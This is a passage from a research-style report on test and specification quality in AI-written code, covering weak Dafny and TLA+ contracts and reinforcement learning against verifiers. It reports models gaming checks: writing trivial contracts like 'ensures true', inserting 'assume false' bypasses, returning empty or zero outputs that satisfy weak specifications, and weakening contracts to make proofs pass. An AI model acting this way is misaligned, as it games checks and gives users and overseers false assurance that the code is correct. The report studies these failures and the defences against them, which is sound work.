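| Mutation score, largest projects | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Tests that also pass on stubs | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |

The agents' test suites were better than the human ones on average, although Codex's were not better on the largest projects (5,000 to 10,000 lines of code). Some of the advantage came from the number of tests. Claude Code wrote an average of 299 per project, compared with 47 for Codex, which gives a reviewer far more to read.

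The agents' prompt ruled out tests that assert nothing, but about one test in nine still passed on the stubs. The rate for human-written tests is about the same. Some of these tests may be sound, since a test checking that a search returns None for a missing key will also pass on a stub that returns None.

These scores measure how well the tests detect changes in the behaviour of projects that already worked. They don't show whether an agent would notice a bug in its own code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* comes a little closer with a 2026 experiment that mutated patches agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The agents' own tests killed 68.1% of 1,962 mutants, while the benchmark's hidden tests killed 77.1%. Only 5.2% of the mutants were killed by the agents' tests but missed by both the hidden tests and the older tests in the same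 files.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) also finds Claude's tests no weaker than human ones, using the test suites of Django and pandas for comparison. It warns that mutation scores have no validated absolute scale, so a score of 80% does not mean the tests would catch 80% of real bugs.

Agents do not seem especially prone to leaving assertions out of tests. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) analysed 114,134 merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) in 391 Java projects. Within the same project and for changes of similar size, tests added with an agent's help were more likely to check a result than tests added without one (odds ratio 1.71). But developers may have rejected or repaired the worst tests before merging, and the odds ratio does not measure whether the checks were strong or correct.

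*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) found that among commits that changed tests, 36% of those by agents added a mock, compared with 26% of the rest. The study covered 1.2 million commits made in 2025 to 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Hora and Robbes detected mocks by searching for names that contain words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and a manual check confirmed 94 of 100. This method does not distinguish a mock that replaces a slow database from one that replaces the function under test, so the study does not show how much of the additional mocking is harmful.

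### When the code already has a bug

The experiments most relevant to a model testing its own work start with faulty code. An early one, *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), found that model-written tests mainly captured the program's actual behavior, so they were poor at finding bugs. Two larger experiments from 2026 quantified the problem.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted small faults in 145 past changes to three Python libraries. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could expose with a test when shown both the correct and the faulty code. They then gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change, the faulty code after it, and the difference between them. The model wrote a test for the changed lines and could revise it up to six times to make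 it pass. The researchers ran each final test on both the faulty and the correct version.

| | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |
| Pass only on the faulty version | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Pass only on the correct version | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Pass on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fail on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that pass only when the bug is present were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal it. The problem is worse than the table suggests for anyone who keeps only passing tests, as most test-generation tools do. All the revealing tests fail on the faulty code, so the tool discards them. Of the remaining tests, 11% to 29% require the bug, depending on the library.

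In one SciPy example, the planted fault inverted a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the bug-demanding tests expected an exception, compared with 3% to 9% of the revealing ones. A reviewer short of time could therefore start with the tests that expect an exception and check whether the requirement calls for one.

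Charoosaei and colleagues also carried each such test forward through the project's later changes, and at the end 83% to 91% still passed only if the bug was present. When someone fixes the bug, the test will fail and make the fix look like a mistake. However, the planted faults are artificial, Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the procedure pushed it towards tests that pass.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, used bugs that models had made. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten solutions to every task in three sets of Python exercises. For each task, the researchers kept the wrong solution that failed the fewest reference tests, so the bugs were hard to find. They then had the model write tests both in the conversation where the faulty code had appeared and in a fresh session that contained only the task description.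 They counted a bug as found if at least one test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests written from the description alone found about 25% of the bugs, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. All five models showed this difference, with or without reasoning mode. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both workflows, so coverage would not have distinguished the two workflows. The description-only tests detected more bugs even though they often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, which suggests that their expected values were more often right.

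### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The results of Konstantinou and colleagues support writing tests from the requirement before the model sees the code, even if the requirement is described vaguely. On one of the exercise sets, they made the descriptions vague in three ways. Tests written from these descriptions alone still found 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more bugs than tests written from the original descriptions and the code.

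*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma, 2026) offers weaker support, based on ten real bugs in a Java library. Five models wrote the expected results from a plain-language requirement without seeing any code, and those results agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. However, the requirements came from the bug fixes, so each already described the behaviour that the bug had broken, which ordinary requests rarely do.

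Even so, 25% is a low detection rate. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) made the task even easier by giving models inputs known to trigger the fault, with expected results generated from a description of the intended behaviour. The tests found at most about 30% of the faults. Both experiments excluded easy bugs, so detection rates on ordinary code should be higher, but passing a requirement-first suite is still modest evidence that the code is correct.

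A separate test author helps only if it doesn't see the code. Konstantinou and colleagues also tried a fresh session that received both the description and the faulty program. Its bug detection rate was 13.2 percentage points lower than that of a session with the description alone, about the same loss as staying in the original conversation. Adding the description to the code improved detection by only 1.9 points over the code alone. So starting a new chat and pasting in the program should not count as independent testing. The experiment used the same model for the code and the tests, so it does not show whether a different model would do better.

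Changing the instructions did little by comparison. When models were asked to summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check their own tests, their tests were still 13 to 16 points behind the description-only tests. Pasternak and colleagues tried a prompt that told Codex to derive expected results from a contract or an independent calculation, and never to change one just to match the output. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from 70.0% to 73.6%, and the share of tests that pass on stubs fell from 3.9% to 3.6%. They did not report whether copied values became rarer, which is the main effect the instruction should have had.

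Property-based tests avoid copied values in another way. The test states a condition that every answer must meet, and a tool generates many inputs. With the Python library Hypothesis, the list maximum needs only this:

```python
@given(lists(integers(), min_size=1))
def test_maximum(a):
    m = maximum(a)
    assert m in a
    assert all(x <= m for x in a)
```

These are the two postconditions of the good contract. There is no expected number to copy, and the generated lists soon include one whose largest element is not first. The test should kill all eight non-equivalent mutants in the table. The case for property-based tests rests mostly on this reasoning. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites recent work on using models to write such properties, but gives no figures for how many bugs the properties catch in model-written code.

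The easiest check is to run each new test on a version of the code known to be wrong. A stub that returns None exposes tests that have no assertions, swallow failures or mock the function they are supposed to test. A mutant, which is a copy of the code with a small deliberate fault, can expose subtler gaps. *Who Verifies the Builder?* describes ACH, a system at Meta that generates mutants for a particular kind of fault and then generates tests that detect them. For a bug fix, the best wrong version is the code before the fix, because a test that passes on that code does not test the fix.

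This check can miss a copied value. The test that expects 5 for [5, 3, 7] fails on a stub, as it should, but it would also fail on a correct program. To catch the wrong value, a reviewer has to work out at least a few expected values from the requirement. It also helps to ask the model for any test that failed when first written, along with the change that made it pass, because the bug may have caused the failure.

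## How users' requests, examples and reviews lead to easy specifications

The person who asks a model for a specification can make it easier to satisfy without editing it. They may leave out part of the requirement, supply an example contract with few conditions, or tell the model to make the proof pass by any means. They may also approve the result without reading it.

### What a short request leaves out

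Suppose a user asks for a verified method that sorts a list of integers. The obvious condition is that no element of the output is larger than the next:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |b| - 1 ==> b[i] <= b[i+1]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this method, which returns an empty list whatever the input, because the specification lacks the clause `ensures multiset(a) == multiset(b)`. That clause requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. Goldweber, Yu and colleagues use the same example in *IronSpec* (2024) and observe that many newcomers to verification make this mistake. People who ask a colleague to sort a list wouldn't usually mention this requirement, so a user's request probably won't either, and the model has to supply it.

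Even people who know the subject can write specifications that are too easy to satisfy. *The Specification Spectrum*, a post about how vague prompts force models to guess what developers want, recommends property-based tests and gives one for sorting. The test checks only that the output is in order, so a function that always returns an empty list passes. That function would fail both of the post's ordinary tests, one of which expects [1, 2, 3] for the input [1, 3, 2].

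When a request names a well-known system, the model may reuse a famous description of it. The SysMoBench team, which built a benchmark for models that write specifications of real systems, gives an example in a 2026 article for ACM SIGOPS. They asked Claude to specify how the database etcd implements Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several servers in agreement. The specification passed the syntax check and the model checker, but it came from the appendix of the Raft paper and had very little to do with etcd.

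Models can write better specifications when given fuller descriptions. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models wrote preconditions and postconditions from natural-language descriptions of functions, and an automatic verifier used those contracts to find 14 real bugs in a collection of Python programs. A trivial contract can't expose a bug in a program's results, so at least some of these contracts were not trivial. The preconditions also reduced false alarms.

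### Properties that could hardly fail

TLA+ is a language for describing how a concurrent or distributed system moves from one state to the next, together with properties the system should have. A tool called TLC checks the properties in every state that a finite version of the system can reach. TLA+ users call the whole file a specification, but in this report the description of the system counts as the program, and only the properties count as the specification.

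In March 2026, Hillel Wayne, a consultant and expert in the specification language TLA+, published *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a case study of AI-written specifications. A year earlier, he had argued that AI multiplies what experts can do with TLA+. By 2026, 4% of the TLA+ specifications on GitHub contained the word "Claude", and he saw this as a chance to study the results beginners get with AI. His example is a project with AI-written files in TLA+ and Alloy, another specification language.

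The Alloy file describes when a node may import a snapshot of data. Let P mean "the policy allows unsigned imports" and Q mean "the snapshot is signed". The file defines

canImport = P or Q

and gives Alloy two properties to check:

- if not P and not Q, then not canImport
- if Q, then canImport

Both properties follow from the definition by logic alone, so they hold for every policy and every snapshot. Wayne says they check, at most, that the definition is written correctly. Like a contract copied from the code, they only repeat what the description already contains. The file also failed to compile because it used a standard module without importing it, and Wayne concludes that nobody had ever run it.

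The TLA+ file is a little better. When the system detects a malicious payload, one step sets "gadgetDetected" to true and "decision" to "block". The property requires "decision" to be "block" whenever "gadgetDetected" is true, so only another step could violate it, by changing one variable without the other.

Wayne calls these "obvious" properties. They help an author confirm that the description behaves as expected, but he thinks the real value is in "subtle" properties, which fail because of concurrency, nondeterminism, or bad behaviour spread over several steps. In a system that passes snapshots between nodes, a subtle property might be that a node with a strict policy never receives unsigned data through a more permissive neighbour. He also found that liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, were missing. He and a client explicitly asked Claude for a good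 liveness property, or one restricting how the state may change in a single step, and could not get either.

Wayne gives one counterexample, in which the engineer Cheng Huang used AI to write a specification with the property that no read returns an older version of data than one already committed. That property depends on the order of events across the whole history, so it can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Wayne suggests that the AI may have done better here because Huang's system already had a complete specification in another language, or because Huang is an expert and knew what to ask for. If expertise is the reason, an expert can get a useful specification from the same model that gives a beginner a trivial one.

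This evidence comes from one project, though Wayne also says he sees the problem in almost every AI-written specification. He did not count them, and he wrote that the article might be obsolete by June.

Two larger evaluations tested models on TLA+. One is SysMoBench. The other is by Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*

| | Wayne | SysMoBench | Bisharat and colleagues |
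|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a beginner's project | source code of 11 real systems | comments from 26 human-written specifications |
| What it assessed | whether the properties could fail | whether the file compiles, runs, matches recorded runs of the system, and satisfies properties from a fixed template | whether the file parses and passes TLC |
| Models | not named for the project | 11, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 | 25 open-weight and 5 proprietary, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
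| Result | properties true by definition, or nearly so | near-perfect syntax, but averages of about 46% for matching the system and 41% for the properties | 26.6% parsed and 8.6% passed TLC under the best prompts for open-weight models; 100% and 26.9% for GPT-5 |

Neither evaluation measured whether a model chooses good properties. SysMoBench supplies the properties, and a model only adapts them to the names used in each file. Bisharat and colleagues call a file semantically correct if TLC accepts it, but TLC also accepts properties that are true by definition. Their figures understate what the models can do. The open-weight models had no TLC passes with three of the four prompting methods, and by the paper's own breakdown, at least 97% of those failures came from problems in the test environment, such as modules that TLC could not find.

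SysMoBench uncovered a different way for a check to become too easy, when the description of the system leaves out states the real system enters. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates other distributed programs, servers hold elections in numbered rounds. When a server receives a message from a later round, it advances its own round number and then processes the message. Claude Sonnet's description allowed a server to process a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own. TLC therefore never explored the states that follow a message from a later round, and a property that fails only in those states would pass. This is close to a vacuous precondition but harder to spot, because every other part of the description still runs.

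The SysMoBench team reports that Specula, an agent they built for this work, now gets full scores for matching the systems and satisfying the properties. This suggests that better tools can largely fix the description. It doesn't show whether an agent would choose strong properties if nobody supplied them.

### How a weak example spreads

Models copy the examples they are given. Most of that pipeline's verified files had no postcondition, perhaps partly because the worked example in its prompt had none. A weak contract can also carry over from one programming language to another without any new mistake.

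In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They use "vericoding" to mean having a model write verified code from a formal specification. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and software documentation, and used language models to translate many of them between the three languages.

One Lean task is to write a function that computes the convolution of two lists, an operation that combines them by multiplying and adding their elements. The theorem requires only this of the result:

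result.length = arr1.length + arr2.length − 1

The Lean specification only constrains the length of the output, so a function that returns the right number of zeros satisfies it. The Verus version has the same single condition, so it faithfully translates a contract that was already too weak. The Lean file also leaves the definition of a helper function for the sum as "sorry", and the Verus file gives that helper a placeholder body that returns 0.0.

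In another task, a Dafny contract used functions that split the input into lines and words, but the file never defined them. The model that translated the contract into Verus invented definitions. Its line-splitting function ignores the input and always returns the single line "dummy", and its word-splitting function does the same. The model also replaced the precondition, which had described a valid grid of numbers, with "true". That change alone makes the contract harder to satisfy, because the program must handle every input. The invented functions are more dangerous, because any postcondition that uses them to parse the input places no condition on how the program treats the real input.

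Bursuc and colleagues had a language model compare each translation with its source. This can catch a translator that replaces a difficult postcondition with "ensures true", but it can't catch the omission in the convolution contract, because the translation matches the source. The model that writes the program can't repair the omission either, because in vericoding it normally sees only the formal text, without a natural-language description.

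The benchmark also contains a contract that looks thorough and still accepts an empty list. The task, which comes from *CLEVER*, is to sort a list and remove duplicates. The contract requires the result to be sorted and also requires, for every x:

x is in the result if and only if (x is in the input, and x occurs exactly once in the result)

The contract accepts an empty result, and a model submitted the empty list with a valid proof. When the result is empty, "x is in the result" is false for every x, and the other side of the "if and only if" is also false because x occurs zero times in the result. For the input [5, 3, 5, 2], the contract would accept [2, 5] as well as the correct [2, 3, 5]. An "if and only if" often fixes a weak contract, but this one should have the count in a separate clause, leaving "x is in the result if and only if x is in the input". The empty list would have failed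 the example test in the file's comments.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source to estimate how common such faults were. Roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. The sample was only about 120 outputs, with eight or nine sources per language, and it gave small sources the same weight as large ones. The researchers found many weak specifications in Verus that came from translation, while some of the weak ones in Lean came from the original benchmarks.

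Elsewhere, the paper says that people checked one group of specifications, taken from the documentation of the numerical library NumPy, by hand, but that "some specs have slipped past". It also gives every group a quality score out of 100, but the score counts placeholders, near-duplicates and similar defects, and does not measure how strong the specifications are. A group of 4,006 Lean tasks scores 99.3, although the paper says in another place that these tasks' specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

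Bursuc and colleagues argue that a faulty specification still makes a valid vericoding task, though not the one they intended. That is fair if the aim is to measure how well models write proofs, but a user who wanted a convolution would not be satisfied with code that meets the specification by returning a list of zeros.

### "Make it verify"

If a list-maximum method returns the first element but its contract correctly specifies the maximum, Dafny reports that it can't prove the result is at least as large as every element. A user who doesn't read Dafny might paste the error into a chat and write "make it verify".

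The model can replace the body with a loop that finds the maximum, which is what the user wants. It can also delete the failed postcondition, add "requires |a| == 1", or assume the condition it could not prove. All four edits follow the instruction, and the last three each change a single line.

The verifier's error messages also encourage easy specifications. Dafny reports an error when a program does less than its contract requires, but not when the contract requires less than the user needs. If a model repairs a file using only these messages, making the contract easier to satisfy will often help, and no later message will prompt the model to undo the change. *Spec-Harness* (2026) proposes testing the precondition and postcondition of a Java contract separately and reporting to the model which clause is too weak or too strong.

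Bursuc and colleagues list changing a postcondition to "ensures true" as one way a model could cheat. Their system prevents this by letting the model fill in only marked parts of the file. They also anticipated that a model could get around this restriction by opening a comment in one marked part and closing it in a later one, so that the verifier would ignore the specification in between. They report that this did not happen.

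A better instruction is to change only the body and the proof and, if the proof still fails, to report an input on which the program breaks the contract. The user should then compare the old and new contracts, because the model may have changed the contract despite the instruction. Sometimes the contract itself is wrong. Without "requires |a| > 0", for example, no program can meet the contract for the maximum. The model should then propose the change separately and explain which inputs or outputs it affects, so that the user decides.

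### Easy specifications that experts wrote

These problems also occur without language models. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found during more than eight months of searching in three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. None was in the distributed protocols that the proofs covered, which is strong evidence that the proofs were effective. Eleven were in unverified code that connected the verified parts to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

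One of those two was that IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues exposed the omission by changing only seven lines of code, and they admit that it was not obvious to them at first. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about it, that they did not understand the correctness condition to include exactly-once behaviour, and that the application could discard duplicates itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Fonseca and colleagues still count it as a bug, because applications generally expect such a library to provide the guarantee.

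The second fault closely resembles Wayne's examples. In a Chapar test program, one user uploads a photo and then a post that announces it. Another user reads the post and, if it says "Uploaded", reads the photo. The program should then have checked that the photo was not empty, but it checked the post instead, which can't be empty at that point because it says "Uploaded". No other assertion correctly checked the property the program was meant to test.

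Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification bugs in six open-source systems written in Dafny, and the systems' developers confirmed all of them. Two were in an Amazon Web Services library for encrypting data. The contracts for its main Encrypt and Decrypt methods were so weak that a program could return a single zero byte for any input and still verify. Both methods returned data with many fields, but the contracts restricted only some of them. The contracts also omitted guarantees that the smaller methods inside Encrypt and Decrypt already provided. The library's actual code appeared to be correct. In TrueSat, a program that solves logic problems, one method's postconditions didn't mention its input. A file server's contracts allowed it to answer every request of certain kinds with an error.

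Three more bugs were in the specification of QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Goldweber and colleagues describe one of these as too strong, because it limited what a malicious computer could do. Like an overly strict precondition, it made the specification of the whole system easier to satisfy, since the safety proof covered only attackers who respected the limit. When they removed the limit, the proof failed, and they then constructed an attack that broke the safety property. The attack worked because another part of the specification wrongly let attackers use honest computers' signatures.

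These cases show that experts leave out the same kinds of conditions as models do. They don't show whether experts do it less often, because neither study counted how many adequate specifications the systems contained. The systems were also much larger than the exercises in most model benchmarks.

### Whether reviewers notice

Lahiri points out that no algorithm can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal request, so at some point a person has to approve it. Developers of verified systems have argued that people can manage this because specifications are much shorter than the programs and proofs, but several failures suggest that short specifications are not always easy to judge. Goldweber and colleagues report that in 2022 the company Notional Finance discovered that attackers could have used a verified program it had already deployed to spend the same money twice. Part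 of the specification was vacuous, and manual inspection had missed it. Expert reviewers of VeriContest also overlooked 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs, and when people labelled Dafny-Synthesis contracts, most of their errors were marking weak contracts as strong.

These cases show that reviewers miss weak contracts, but not how often, because each is a case where someone found the fault later. Measuring the rate would take an experiment in which reviewers judge a known mixture of good and weak contracts. The experiment would also have to include people who can't read formal notation, since the evidence above is mostly about experts.

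Reviewers' own tests help, but they may have the same blind spots as the reviewers. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) evaluated 24 models on writing contracts from descriptions and warns that the contracts can "look deceptively correct". It found that developers' tests were often biased, even when they ran every line of the code, and that adding automatically generated tests was critical for rejecting wrong contracts.

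Some systems, such as those of Li and colleagues and of Zeng and colleagues, translate the contract back into plain language for the user to approve. Zeng and colleagues used a model in place of the user, so their test does not show what a person would notice. Users will probably miss omissions with this method. An accurate translation of the weak sorting contract is "the output is in ascending order", which is very close to what the user asked for. A user who didn't think to say that the output must contain the same numbers as the input is unlikely to notice that the translation leaves this out too.

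A question about a particular output is harder to misread. Under the weak contract, [1, 6, 7, 2] could become [1, 42, 100] or an empty list, and anyone can say whether that is acceptable. Fonseca and colleagues produced such a question for IronFleet by combining its specification with that of a simple counter application and proving that the counter could hold any value after a single operation. This result is much easier to discuss with a user than the definition of exactly-once behaviour.

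Goldweber and colleagues turn such questions into a method. The reviewer writes down a specific input and output, states whether the specification should allow the pair, and has Dafny try to prove it. They wrote 70 of these small proofs for five of their own specifications, in which they had planted faults, and together the proofs exposed every fault. Only 21 needed extra help, averaging 1.7 lines. But the same people planted the faults and wrote the tests, so a user who knows less about what to look for would probably find fewer.

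Some questions are too simple to expose a fault in the contract. Two of the 21 tests for sorting exposed none of the ten planted faults for this reason. Asking whether sorting [1, 2] may return [1, 2], for example, doesn't reveal that the contract also accepts an empty list. It works better to show the user two differing outputs from a tool such as DafnyCert and ask whether the difference matters. If the user says it doesn't, as IronFleet's developers did, the contract can stay as it is, with a note for later readers about what it leaves out.

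## Training models against a verifier

Developers also use verifiers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, a program gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A verifier suits this well because it runs automatically without human labels and very rarely accepts a false proof. But it checks only whether the code meets the stated specification, so training on its results can teach a model to write easy specifications or exploit those already in its training tasks.

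### Why a trivial contract outscores a good one

Most of the experiments below use a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close variant. For each task, the model writes a group of answers, often eight, and the method compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. If the rewards are r₁, …, r₈, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₈)) / std(r₁, …, r₈)

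where "std" is the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model sees a correct program for the list maximum and has to add a contract and the loop invariants that the proof needs. The reward is 1 if Dafny accepts the result and 0 if it doesn't. A group of eight answers might look like this:

| Answers | Contract | Verifies? | Reward | Advantage |
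|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | good contract, but a faulty loop invariant | no | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | "ensures true" | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | at least every element | yes | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | good contract with a working proof | yes | 1 | +1 |

The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so training pushes the model equally hard towards "ensures true" and towards the good contract with a working proof. It pushes the model away from the four answers that stated the right condition and failed only in the proof.

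The effect is stronger early in training, when the model can rarely prove anything difficult. If seven good contracts fail and a single "ensures true" verifies, the trivial contract gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this in *SpecRL* as a local optimum, because a trivial contract that verifies can outscore a meaningful one that fails, and a model that has learned to write trivial contracts may need many further updates before it writes meaningful ones again.

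A model can learn to write trivial contracts without understanding that it is cheating. It only has to write one now and then for training to reinforce the behavior. The same problem arises when the contract is fixed and the model writes only the program. If the contract is easy, a wrong program that meets it gets the same reward as a correct one and is often simpler to write.

### Training on contracts that the model could not change

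Tan tested the case with fixed contracts. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 618 Dafny tasks from the vericoding benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues. The tasks had started out as exercises in APPS, a collection of programming problems. Each one typically gave the model a description in English, a contract and an empty method to fill in. The model wrote eight answers per task, and each answer earned one of three rewards:

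- 1 if the program built and verified
- 0.1 if it built but did not verify
- 0 otherwise

An answer also scored 0 if it contained a proof bypass such as "assume false", or if it changed a "requires" or "ensures" clause, so a model could not raise its score by weakening the contract.

Before training, the mean reward on 265 held-out tasks was 0.022. It peaked at 0.581 after 430 training steps. By step 500, the reward on the training tasks had reached 0.752, but the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539, which suggests the model was overfitting.

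These numbers are mean rewards, not success rates, although the thesis sometimes writes them as percentages. If v is the share of programs that verified and b the share that only built, then

v + 0.1b = 0.581, with v + b ≤ 1

so between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified. The starting value of 0.022 is harder to interpret. It could mean that 2.2% verified, or that none did and 22% built.

To find out where the improvement came from, Tan read the model's answers to five held-out tasks, which the training run had logged at every checkpoint. One task was a packing problem whose contract required only that the result not be negative, and the model returned 0. The ladder exercise in VeriEquivBench has the same postcondition and the same one-line solution. Another task asked for the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The file contained a helper function that computed ab − a − b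 + 1, and the contract required the result to equal that function's value. The model's whole program was a call to the helper.

Tan calls both specification hacking, but they do different harm. The packing program is wrong. The farm program is correct as long as the helper is, so a user would have no reason to complain, but it is a problem for training because the model received the full reward without working anything out.

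The reward of 0.1 for programs that compiled but did not verify caused a third problem. The model drifted towards templates that compile, whether or not they verify. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which helps explain why so small a reward matters. If one answer in a group earns 0.1 and the other seven earn 0, the first answer's advantage is 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. When no answer in the group verifies, the model is therefore trained only to write programs that compile.

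Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that the model exploited easy contracts, but not what share of the 0.581 came from them. Tan also observed that the logged answers became shorter and changed less from one checkpoint to the next. Exploitation could explain both changes, but so could the model settling on short correct answers.

### What happened after filtering

Tan then tried to remove the faulty tasks. He widened the pool to all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.5 rate each one from 0 to 3 on how faithfully the contract matched the description, how much of the solution it gave away, and how hard the task was. He kept 1,149 tasks. The APPS group lost the most, with 196 of 677 tasks left (29%), compared with 58% of tasks from the other sources.

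The filter also removed tasks for being too simple or for giving away the answer, so the discarded half doesn't show how many contracts were too weak. Bursuc and colleagues estimate from a small sample that roughly 9% of their benchmark has weak specifications.

On the filtered tasks, a new training run began at a mean held-out reward of 0.003, peaked at 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by the end. If the reward had the same three levels, between 16% and 25% of programs verified at the peak, and between 0% and 9.7% at the end. The reward on the training tasks also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

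Tan's explanation is that the filter made the reward more honest but too rare to learn from. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. If each answer verifies independently with probability p, the chance that a group of K answers contains both successes and failures is

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts has a 99% chance of containing both successes and failures when p is one half, but only an 8% chance when p is 1%. Easy contracts had given the model many tasks on which it sometimes succeeded. Without them, every attempt probably failed in most groups.

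The fall from 0.581 to 0.247 does not measure how much of the first result came from easy contracts, because the second run also used harder tasks from more sources and asked for answers in a different format. Even a model that had never exploited a contract would have scored lower on the second run.

In a later run, Tan used a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and gave it up to four attempts at each task, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure. The reward was 1 for verifying on the first attempt, 0.75 on the second, and progressively less on later attempts. Changing the contract or using a bypass now brought a penalty of 0.5 instead of a reward of zero. The share of held-out tasks that the model verified within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end.

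The starting value of 5.4% is a better comparison for this 31.1% than the earlier run's 9.7%, which the thesis's abstract uses, because 9.7% is the mean staged reward of a smaller model with one attempt. Tan acknowledges that the later run changed several things at once and is not a controlled test of the error messages.

The model also appears to have learned little about repairing proofs. Of 90 logged held-out successes, 87 came on the first attempt. In the training logs, 293 of the 558 runs that began with a failure later collapsed into empty or nearly empty edits. These edits generally went unrewarded, since an empty program seldom verifies against a nontrivial contract.

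### Easy proofs can spread without any training

Easy proofs can become dominant even when a model's weights do not change. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes an early system that shows how this can happen. The system translated Dafny programs into Verus with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from the same year. Because there were very few Verus programs to learn from, it worked in rounds. The model produced many translations of each program and repaired the promising ones using Verus's error messages. Translations that passed every check went into a pool, which supplied examples for the prompts in the next round.

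Aggarwal and colleagues ran this process on 100 programs with Verus as the only check. At first, a single translation contained the bypass "assume (false)". Verus accepted that translation, so it became an example for later prompts. The model copied the bypass, the copies also passed and became examples, and soon the model was using it everywhere. The number of accepted translations kept rising while the number of correct ones levelled off.

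Forbidding the statement did not solve the problem, because the model then left small gaps in the translated specifications, wrote trivial specifications, and used a rarely seen option that permits infinite loops.

The complete system therefore put every verified translation through a critique stage with three parts.

The rule model was a fixed list of text searches that rejected files containing "assume (false)", an attribute that makes Verus skip a function, or a trivial precondition.

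The comparison model was a language model that judged whether the Verus translation's specifications and algorithms matched those of the Dafny original. The system collected several judgments and rejected the translation if enough were negative.

The exploit model received the translated specification and tried to satisfy it with a simple, often useless program, such as one that returns an empty array. The system allowed up to 32 attempts per specification and discarded the translation if any of them verified. Successful attempts became examples for the exploit model in later rounds, so it had more programs to copy from as the translations got harder.

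The system ended with 247 accepted translations, from about 44% of the 562 source programs, and 579 successful attacks. Those attacks show that relying on the verifier alone would have let many easy specifications into the pool.

The exploit model does what DafnyCert does with mutants, but it looks for obviously useless programs, so it can miss a specification with a subtler gap. The comparison model, like the translation check of Bursuc and colleagues, cannot catch a weakness already in the original. Aggarwal and colleagues removed the whole stage at once, so the experiment does not show how much each part contributed. They also did not have people count the easy specifications that got through.

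Anyone who keeps a folder of verified programs as examples for a coding agent is running a small version of this loop. A weak contract that gets into the folder will influence the contracts the agent writes next.

### Rewarding contracts that imply a reference

Text searches catch known tricks, but rewarding strong contracts requires a way to measure their strength. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) used a reference contract for this in *Re:Form*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to add the missing specification to finished Dafny code.

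The first reward depended only on whether a contract compiled and verified. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the share of contracts that verified rose sharply, while their quality kept falling. The model left out clauses that it could not prove and wrote trivial contracts instead. Because both changes happened in the same run, this is the clearest measurement of the effect from the example with eight answers.

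Yan and colleagues then added what they call a subset reward. A contract earns it if Dafny can prove two statements, where P and Q are the reference precondition and postcondition, and P′ and Q′ are the model's:

1. P ⇒ P′
2. P ⇒ (Q′ ⇒ Q)

The first check requires the model's contract to permit every input that the reference permits. The second requires the model's postcondition to guarantee at least as much as the reference on those inputs. If the reference is the good contract for the list maximum, "ensures true" fails the second check because it does not imply that the result is in the list. A contract with the right postconditions but the extra precondition "the list has length one" fails the first check because the reference permits longer lists.

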